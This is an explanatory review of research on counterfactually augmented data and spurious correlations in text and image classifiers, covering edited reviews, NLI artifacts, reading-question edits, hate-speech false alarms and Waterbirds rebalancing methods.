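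The linear classifier behaved as predicted. Without the edited words, it still classified 76.7% of original film reviews correctly, but its accuracy on Yelp was close to chance. It classified only 17.1% of revised film reviews correctly because it relied on the unedited text, which pointed to the old verdict. Replacing all the unedited words, which make up most of a review, slightly improved its accuracy on Yelp.

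BERT fits the prediction less closely, since replacing all the unedited words also lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, though this is less than half the loss from replacing the edited words. When the researchers replaced only 30% of the unedited words, BERT's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.1% on Yelp and from 76.2% to 79.2% on Amazon, and hardly changed on film reviews. Replacing all the unedited words destroys the sentences, which probably reduces BERT's accuracy more than that of a classifier that only weighs individual words.

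The researchers repeated the test with words that a program picked out as important to a trained classifier, and the pattern did not appear. This is unsurprising, because if a classifier relies on "horror", such a program will highlight "horror". Four automatic methods for reversing a review's sentiment produced less useful training data than the human editors did.

The linear model treats the words as causes of the label, as they are when someone reads a review and labels it. Kaushik and colleagues also consider the opposite direction, in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words. In that case, genre can help even a classifier that interprets the text perfectly, because the words may leave the opinion unclear. The editor's job is then to imagine what the same reviewer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion. Both interpretations predict the same result in the noise test,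 so the results don't show which is right.

### Minimal pairs as a test

Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in one sound and have different meanings, such as "bat" and "pat". A review and its revision are a minimal pair in a broader sense, since they are nearly identical but have different labels. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use such pairs only for testing. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test example, usually with different correct answers. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the experts who created a dataset write the edits without looking at any model's answers, so that the test isn't biased towards one model's weaknesses.

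"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) presents contrast sets for ten language datasets, including one made from the 488 test reviews in the 2019 study. One edit changed "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious". Three people spent about 70 hours on these reviews and 100 others.

Contrast sets also allow a stricter score called consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten reviews, each with one revision, and gets nine originals and eight revisions right. Its accuracy is 85%. If its three mistakes are in different pairs, it gets seven pairs completely right, so its consistency is 70%. If two of the mistakes are in the same pair, its consistency is 80%. A classifier that uses only the unedited text gives both versions the same verdict, so its accuracy is 50% and its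 consistency is zero. Random guessing also gets 50% accuracy on average, but 25% consistency.

BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the experts' revisions, and it classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs (its consistency). That is about as low as the two accuracies allow, so pairs with both versions misclassified must have been rare. In roughly 22% of pairs, BERT gave both versions the same label. The revisions weren't harder for people, who scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on the matching revisions. The experts' revisions may have been harder for BERT than the crowd workers' revisions, since a BERT model in the 2019 study with a similar score on originals (93.2%) got 88.3% of the crowd workers' revisions right.

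A low consistency score is partly a result of low accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) reanalyses several of the contrast sets to separate the two. On MC-TACO, a set of questions about when and how often everyday events happen, a model had a consistency of only 8.0%. Yet it was more consistent than 95.2% of equally accurate models would be, so its main problem was low accuracy.

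Gardner and colleagues also warn that although contrast sets can reveal a faulty rule, they can't confirm that a model has learned the correct one, since nobody can write every possible edit. *UNMASK* (2026) automates part of the search for faulty rules by having one language model propose surface patterns that a text classifier might be using and another write counterfactual edits to check them.

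### Training on the pairs as pairs

Ordinary training shuffles the reviews, so the program has no information about which revision belongs to which original. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, add a penalty that uses this information. The program represents each review as a list of numbers, x, so an edit is a move from x₁ to x₂. The classifier's gradient, g, is the direction in which a small change to the numbers would raise its output fastest. The penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the edit:

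penalty = 1 − g · (x₂ − x₁) / (‖g‖ ‖x₂ − x₁‖)

It is zero when the two directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the first number in the list measures praise and the second measures how romantic the film is, with horror films at the negative end. A negative review of a horror film is at (−1, −1) and its revision is at (1, −1), so the edit is (2, 0). A linear classifier with weights (1, 0.5) gives the original a total of −1.5 and the revision 0.5, so it gets both verdicts right even though it still uses the genre. Its gradient is (1, 0.5), which isn't parallel to the edit, so the penalty is 0.11. The penalty is zero only if the weight on genre is zero.

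Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on a small network that averages the words at the start of a review and ignores their order. Compared with simply adding the revisions to the training set, the penalty raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.8% on originals and from 88.7% to 91.2% on revisions. It also raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Amazon, 2.3 on Twitter and 1.4 on Yelp. When they paired reviews at random instead, accuracy on film reviews fell to about 50%. Wrong pairs therefore do harm, but the comparison is not very informative, because the penalty had 20 times the weight of the ordinary training loss and would force the classifier to follow meaningless directions.

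In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) worry about the opposite error, in which a classifier relies too heavily on the edited words. They divide a review into a part the editor revises, r, and a part that stays constant, c. A linear classifier scores the original as w₁r + w₂c and the revision as w₁r′ + w₂c. The second term is the same in both, so only w₁ can separate them, and training tends to increase w₁ and neglect w₂. Neglecting w₂ is useful if the constant part is the genre. But the constant part may also contain words that change the meaning of the edited ones, such as "not" in "This movie is not that good", or other opinions, as the low agreement between editors shows. Aligning the gradient with the edit would seem to make this neglect worse.

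PairCFR puts each review and its revision in the same training batch and adds a contrastive loss. This loss rewards the network for giving similar internal representations to reviews with the same verdict and different ones to reviews with opposite verdicts:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the review's similarity to another review with the same verdict, and the sum covers its similarities, s⁻, to every review in the batch with the opposite verdict. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss separates reviews with opposite verdicts. With τ = 0.1, s⁺ = 0.8 and a single opposite review at 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If training reduces the 0.6 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.002. A review differs from its own revision only in the edited words, but it differs from the other opposite reviews in many ways, so the loss encourages the network to use more of the text. The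 total loss is a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary classification loss.

The table compares training methods by average accuracy on Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and a fourth outside collection, SST-2. The columns are four pretrained language models, and every method had the same number of training examples. CouCL, in the first row, also uses a contrastive loss but no revisions. It selects ordinary reviews for which the model's predictions are uncertain and uses them as counterexamples.

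| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa | Sentence-BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews, CouCL | 86.43 | 89.50 | 85.49 | 89.48 |
| Originals and revisions, plain training | 86.34 | 87.65 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| Originals and revisions, gradient penalty | 86.61 | 88.15 | 84.34 | 86.18 |
| Originals and revisions, PairCFR | 87.66 | 89.87 | 85.93 | 89.79 |

PairCFR had the highest average on all four models, while the gradient penalty did worse than plain training on two of them. Most of PairCFR's advantage came from the contrastive loss. On BERT, putting each pair in the same batch raised the average from 86.34% to 86.62%, adding the contrastive loss without the pairing raised it to 87.15%, and doing both raised it to 87.66%. CouCL also beat plain training on the revisions with every model, and on RoBERTa and T5 it came within 0.4 points of PairCFR without using any edited reviews.

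## Sentence pairs and reading questions: where edited data did not beat ordinary data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that models trained on film reviews usually did better on other kinds of text when the training set included edited reviews than when it was an ordinary set of the same size. Researchers who made the same comparison for natural language inference (NLI) and for questions about a passage mostly found no advantage, and in some tests the edited data made results worse. In NLI, a model reads a premise and then a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

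### Cues in NLI data

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs from Stanford. Each worker received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (a contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found signs that the workers had fallen into habits, which they reported in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker produced a contradiction by writing that she was not taking money for them, and a neutral sentence by adding that she was providing for her family. Words such as "nobody" and "no" are therefore associated with contradiction, as is "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo.

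Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It found the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of pairs in MultiNLI (MNLI), a similar collection with more varied texts. Always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. NLI models trained on both sentences also seemed to depend on cues in the hypotheses. One scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest.

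Another cue is word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. The same rule wrongly predicts that the premise entails "The actor was paid by the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them by using negation as a second cue and still keep the overlap rule. Their test, HANS, includes many pairs on which the rule fails. Four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on those pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

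Language models produce similar cues when they write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly classified 86% to 96% of the resulting pairs, compared with 72% of the pairs written by people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses.

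Deleting the offending pairs doesn't solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Another option is to give less weight in training to pairs that a hypothesis-only model answers confidently. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that this lowered agreement with the biased model from 49.85% to 45.00%, a modest change. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels, and editing seems a natural way to do that.

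### Equal numbers of examples

In the NLI data that Kaushik and colleagues collected in 2019, workers edited each original pair four times. They rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and did the same with the premise. The original hypothesis therefore appears with all three labels, so on its own it no longer predicts any of them. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary test pairs when trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, but 44.0% when trained on a total of 8,300 original and edited pairs.

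With both sentences as input, BERT scored 67.1% on edited test pairs after training on the mixed set and 55.4% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. On ordinary SNLI pairs, it did better after training on the ordinary set (77.8%) than on the mixed set (73.5%). Both tests used pairs from the same sources as the training data, so neither measures how the models would do on pairs from other sources.

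Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test on MNLI. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but with more pretraining, on three sets: the 8,300 seeds and edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 seeds alone. They trained it 20 times on each set with different settings, and repeated the training on ordinary pairs with five random samples of SNLI.

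Median accuracy was higher with the edited set than with the seeds, but no higher than with the ordinary set. A comparison with the seeds alone would have credited editing with a gain that came from having five times as much training data. Edits are worth adding when nothing else is available, but on this evidence 6,600 new pairs would have been at least as useful.

One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original wording. The table gives the number of distinct word sequences in each training set.

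| Sequence length | Seeds (1,700) | Seeds and edits (8,300) | Ordinary pairs (8,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the edited set beat the seeds because of this added variety, not because of the contrast between paired examples. Their explanation fits that result, but it fits the comparison with ordinary data less well. The ordinary set contained about 40% more four-word sequences than the edited set, yet gave similar accuracy on MNLI.

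The researchers also used two collections of difficult examples, each aimed at a particular ability or weakness. The edited and ordinary sets gave similar results in most categories, but not for negation. The negation test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but introduces a word associated with contradiction. On this test, the model trained on the edited set did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs, and even worse than the one trained on the 1,700 seeds. Adding more data of the same kind would not normally lower the score, so the edits probably did. On HANS, all the models scored below 3%.

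Some recent studies still compare an augmented set only with the smaller set it came from, without testing the effect of adding ordinary examples instead. For example, *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concerns opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Adding edited examples raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%, and accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. The source of the edits mattered, since edits made by swapping words from a list slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. In *Macro* (2026), machine-written edits from one of the sources lowered accuracy on both classification tasks.

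### Equal budgets

Comparing equal numbers of edited and new examples is fair to editing only if an edit takes as long as writing a new example. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, expected editing to be quicker. They asked professional annotators to write three hypotheses for each premise, either from scratch or by editing text they were given, which was a copy of the premise in some tasks and a similar sentence from elsewhere in others. Annotators took three to four minutes to write all three hypotheses in every case. Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers spent about four minutes on each edited sentence, so their edits may have taken longer than writing new examples, though the two groups had different training and instructions.

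Bowman and colleagues then trained models on 8,500 pairs from each method and trained them further on eight other language tasks. The pairs written in empty boxes gave the best results. Editing copies of the premise had almost eliminated the association between negation and contradiction, but removing this known cue did not make the data more useful for other tasks.

Editing looked better in *More Bang for Your Buck*, where Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" became "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?", which changed the answer from no to yes. The workers also saw a trained model's confidence in the right answer and kept editing until it was low. This produced about 17,000 questions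 in roughly 4,000 groups, each containing an original question and its edits.

If a new question costs 1 and an edit costs r, a group of c questions costs 1 + (c − 1)r. A budget of 1,500 pays for 1,500 new questions, or for the following number of questions in groups of four:

| Cost of an edit (r) | Groups | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 535 | 2,140 |
| 0.33 | 750 | 3,000 |

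When edited questions cost as much as new ones, grouping made no difference on two of the three test sets. Edited data was better value when an edited question cost no more than about 0.6 times as much as a new one. At a ratio of 0.33, the advantage was about 10% on expert-edited questions and 5% on MultiRC, another set of reading questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question but didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost, so they assumed $0.60. If a new question cost $0.30, the ratio would be 0.67 and most of the advantage would disappear.

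They also trained RoBERTa on each complete collection. The ordinary and edited training sets were almost the same size, at about 9,400 and 9,700 questions, while the combined set was twice as large. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test questions | Ordinary | Edited groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| Crowd workers' edits | 68.7 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| Experts' edits | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
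| MultiRC | 70.3 | 76.5 | 78.8 |

Training on edited groups added almost ten points on the crowd workers' edits but nothing on the experts' edits, so the model may have learned how those particular workers edit. The 6.2-point gain on MultiRC is the best evidence for editing when training sets are the same size, but that test has only 260 questions, so the gain is a difference of 16 answers.

### A cause that nobody edits

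In counterfactual augmentation, features that stay the same while the label changes stop predicting the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that this also applies to causes the editor leaves alone. In one of their examples, the premise is that a woman is standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near her are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction, but so would changing "two" to "three". If the editors only change verbs, the same numbers appear with both labels, and the model learns to ignore them.

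Joshi and He make this precise with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature is y times its own average, plus independent noise with variance 1. The averages of all the causes form a vector of length 1, and so do the averages of the spurious cues. Editors change only some of the causes, and a is the sum of the squared averages of the causes they change. It measures the share of the causes' information about the label that the edits cover, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

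We can reduce the many features to three numbers by multiplying each feature by its average and adding up the results within each group. Let A be the total for the edited causes, B for the unedited causes and S for the spurious cues. When the label is y, A has mean ay and variance a, B has mean (1 − a)y and variance 1 − a, and S has mean y and variance 1.

Least-squares regression gives every total that still predicts the label the same weight, 1/(1 + m), where m is the squared length of the averages behind those totals. With ordinary data, all three totals predict the label and m is 2, so the prediction is (A + B + S)/3.

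An edit moves a cause to its average for the opposite label. The label flips while every other feature keeps its value, so those features have no correlation with the label across the originals and edited copies. If editors change every cause, only S loses its weight, and the prediction becomes (A + B)/2, which is the best linear rule that ignores the cues. If they change only some causes and leave B unchanged, B loses its weight too, and the prediction is A/(1 + a).

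The error is the mean squared difference from the best rule, (A + B)/2, on new data where the cues are random. There S has mean 0 and variance 1. Writing E for the average over that data, the two errors are:

without edits: E[((A + B)/6 − S/3)²] = 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6

with partial edits: E[((A + B)/2 − A/(1 + a))²] = 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a)/(2(1 + a))

The next table also shows how often each rule gives the right label.

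| Training data | Prediction | Error | Accuracy, cues as in training | Accuracy, random cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (A + B + S)/3 | 0.17 | 92% | 76% |
| Every cause edited | (A + B)/2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.25 | 0.80A | 0.30 | 69% | 69% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.5 | 0.67A | 0.17 | 76% | 76% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.9 | 0.53A | 0.03 | 83% | 83% |

Partial editing is therefore worse than no editing when a is below 0.5 and better when it is above. Joshi and He give the threshold as 0.767, but this seems to come from a slip in their appendix. In calculating the second error, they set the correlation between the edited and unedited causes to zero, but the two are correlated because both follow the label. The slip changes the last term of the sum from 2a/(1 + a) to a, which raises the error at a = 0.25 from 0.30 to 0.45 and moves the threshold. The accuracies also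 support a threshold of 0.5. With random cues, the ordinary and partly edited rules are equally accurate at exactly a = 0.5, and at 0.767 the partly edited rule is already ahead by 81% to 76%.

The correction makes the result more favourable to editing, but a model can still lose more by ignoring real causes than it gains by ignoring spurious ones. The theoretical model also assumes unlimited data and no useful knowledge from pretraining. A pretrained language model that has learned what numbers mean may not lose that knowledge after training on a few thousand edits, so the effect on real text needed testing.

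### One type of edit at a time

Joshi and He sorted the edited NLI pairs by the type of change the workers had made, such as inserting words or changing a number. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each column of the table shows the percentage of correct answers on one type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers | Negation | Words deleted |
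|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and deletions but reduced accuracy on the other four types. The largest loss was on negation, where accuracy fell from 69% to 55%, although that test has only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements did better on all types, probably because this broad category includes many kinds of change.

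The harm from the other types is less certain than the table suggests. In the appendix, Joshi and He repeated the experiment with several random samples of the training data. Models trained on insertions again did badly on negation, scoring 57.8% against 66.8% for those trained on ordinary pairs. But this time the models trained on replaced words or replaced phrases beat the ordinary average on all six tests. The proportion of edits also matters. When only a tenth of 7,000 training pairs were edits, the model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the model trained on ordinary pairs.

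On BoolQ, Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 ordinary questions with edited ones. Word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit they tested, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on numbers. Negation edits helped less and slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases. Together, these results support the linear model's prediction in some cases, mainly when one narrow type of edit makes up half the training set.

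Joshi and He kept the NLI training set at 1,400 examples, started with insertions, and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, as we would expect if missing variety is the problem.

Edited NLI data were better than ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off with edited data but kept rising with ordinary data. On reading questions, the two were about equal at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited examples made results on MultiRC worse. Khashabi and colleagues' larger edited set did better than ordinary data on MultiRC, and the small size of that test may partly explain why the studies disagree.

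The benefit also depended on pretraining. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A better-pretrained model can probably learn more from the few ordinary examples that contradict a cue, so edits help it less.

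### How editing strengthened a cue

In NLI, workers often insert or remove negation words to change the label, which they don't often do with the word "horror" in film reviews. Suppose "not" appears in 15 original hypotheses, and 10 of these are contradictions. If workers then create 20 more contradictions by inserting "not", and don't use the word in any other edit, the share of contradictions among hypotheses with "not" rises from 67% to 86%.

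Joshi and He found this pattern in the real data. Among pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, contradictions were more common in the edited data than in the seeds. This association must come from the rewritten hypotheses, because edits to the premise leave the hypothesis unchanged and pair it with all three labels. Editing also strengthened the overlap cue. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words were in the premise, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the seeds.

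The researchers then tested whether the stronger negation cue affected trained models. On the test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary data and 49.6% with edited data. On natural MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary data and 55.7% with edited data. These results confirm what Huang and colleagues had suspected about their own negation result.

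Words are also hard to divide into causes and spurious cues, because a negation can affect the label in one sentence and not in another. Removing "no" from "The man has no glasses" changes the label, so the word is a cause there, but the "not" in "and false is not true" has no effect on the label. An editor who changes only real causes can therefore still teach a model to rely on such words where they have no effect.

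### False alarms in detecting sexism and hate speech

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of each training set with edited examples. On posts from a new source, the edited data did beat ordinary data of equal size. BERT's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism, from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech and from 0.83 to 0.85 for sentiment. On posts from the original source, it fell by 0.03 to 0.05 in all three tasks.

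The same group examined the kinds of mistake the models still made in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. Workers often remove sexism from a sentence by removing the reference to women. For instance, one changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". The word "females" is a cause of the label in that sentence, but a model that learns from many such edits may flag any post that mentions women, including posts by people reporting abuse.

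Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested the models on posts that contain gendered words or name a social group, and on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases that includes many harmless mentions of such groups. The table shows BERT's results. A false alarm is a harmless post that the model flags, and a miss is a sexist or hateful post that it does not flag.

| Test | False alarms, ordinary data | False alarms, with edits | Misses, ordinary data | Misses, with edits |
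|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, posts naming a group | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In the first three rows, the models trained with edits raised more false alarms and missed fewer harmful posts. The same would happen if a model simply flagged more posts of every kind. An ordinary model with a lower threshold for flagging might give similar results, and Sen and colleagues don't compare the models at equal rates of missed cases. The higher false-alarm rates are a problem for anyone who uses the models as they are, but they don't show that the edits made the models worse at telling harmless posts from harmful ones.

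On HateCheck's hate-speech cases, the model trained with edits made both kinds of mistake less often. The cases that only this model got right included friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues think this is because 55% of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, so the model had also learned from examples in which the wording around a group's name decided the label.

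They tested this idea by training separate models on different types of edit. Models trained only on edits to gendered or group-naming words had high false-alarm rates on HateCheck for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as inserting a negation, reduced false alarms without lowering the F1 score. Mixing had a smaller effect for sexism on posts from the original source, lowering the false-alarm rate from 29% with edits to gendered words alone to 25%.

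## Birds on the wrong background: rebalancing compared with editing

It is hard to change one feature of a sentence without changing others. In an image, the cause and the spurious cue often occupy separate regions, so researchers can control each one precisely. They can also rebalance the data, which means leaving the images as they are and changing how much each kind of image counts in training.

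Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard test, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, which makes the background a spurious cue. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

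| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right but misclassifies every bird in the two mismatched groups. This failure shows up in worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any one group, which is zero for this classifier.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group, waterbirds on land. The average weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by only about half a point. The network also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had memorised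 those birds without learning to ignore the background.

### Four ways to rebalance

Subsampling drops examples until the groups are equal in size. On Waterbirds, it keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each of the other groups, discarding more than 95% of the data. In the remaining 224 images, the background matches the bird exactly half the time, so it is useless as a cue.

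Reweighting keeps every image but draws equally often from each group, so each waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. A large network can memorise the repeated images, and once it fits the whole training set, there is no error left to reweight. Reweighting therefore depends on stopping training early or adding a penalty that prevents a perfect fit. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got their best reweighted result on Waterbirds after about three passes through the data, while their best subsampled network trained for about 175 passes through its much smaller set.

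Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: the largest L_g(θ) among the groups g

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for its average loss on group g. The program gives each group a share of the training weight. It repeatedly multiplies each share by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose all four shares are 25%, η is 1, and the loss is 1.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups. One update raises the share for waterbirds on land to 45%. Reweighting sets the weights by group size alone, whereas group DRO adjusts them according to the network's loss on each group.

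Group DRO can't help a network that has memorised every training example either. With standard settings, the network's worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, and a much stronger penalty on large parameters raised this to 84.6%. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size, because networks generalise less well from small groups. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

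The fourth method changes only the network's last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network on all the data as usual, discard the last layer, and fit a new one to a small set with groups of equal size, taken from the validation data. In the validation data, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

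This can work only if the earlier layers have learned to recognise the bird. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested ordinary networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual 95% mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% without them. For a network trained with no mismatched birds, the same measure rose from 38.4% to about 94%.

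A made-up example shows how both figures can be true of one network. Suppose the bird and the background each score 1 for water and −1 for land, and the network adds the bird's score to 1.5 times the background's. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On a grey background, which scores zero, the same bird gets 1 and is classified correctly. The new last layer only has to reduce the background's weight from 1.5 to below 1.

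The same holds for harder cases. Networks trained on Shah and colleagues' images, which joined a digit to a vehicle, classified them without using the vehicle at all. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier layers still contained information about the vehicle. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

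### Simple balancing against group DRO

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, from the three studies.

| Training method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 85.5 | 74.9 |
| Subsampling | – | 89.1 | – |
| Reweighting | 88.0 | 87.6 | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 87.1 | – |
| Last layer retrained | – | – | 92.9 |

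The results for ordinary training differ by more than 20 points, which is more than most of the remedies add. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This search probably explains why their ordinary network did so well. A remedy can therefore look impressive just because its baseline had poor settings.

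When both methods were tuned equally, subsampling matched group DRO on Waterbirds to within the variation between runs. Idrissi and colleagues also tested CelebA (celebrity faces, with blond hair as the label and gender as the cue), a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and MNLI. Across the three datasets other than MNLI, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling was also faster, taking about five minutes per pass compared with 39 for group DRO.

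On MNLI, group DRO did much better than subsampling, with 78.0% against 68.9%. The cue there is a negation word in the hypothesis, and only 7% of the training pairs have one. Subsampling to equalise the six groups leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, so it discards almost all the data to remove a cue that most pairs don't contain. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that simple balancing suits cases where the cue dominates the data.

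*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The position of that boundary depends on extreme examples, and a larger group tends to contain more of them. When extreme examples are common enough, discarding data until the groups are the same size lowers the worst group's error.

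### What rebalancing requires

Someone has to know what the cue is and label it. Some methods avoid these labels in training. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains one network briefly, then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong, on the assumption that they contradict the cue. But in Idrissi and colleagues' tests it scored 85.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as ordinary training, and it still needed validation data with cue labels to choose its settings. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy across the four datasets by 10 points for subsampling and by 15 or more for several other methods.

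The group labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% of ordinary training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls advance access to group labels "common but unrealistic". It instead analyses automatically what the classifier relies on and sorts the images into groups accordingly.

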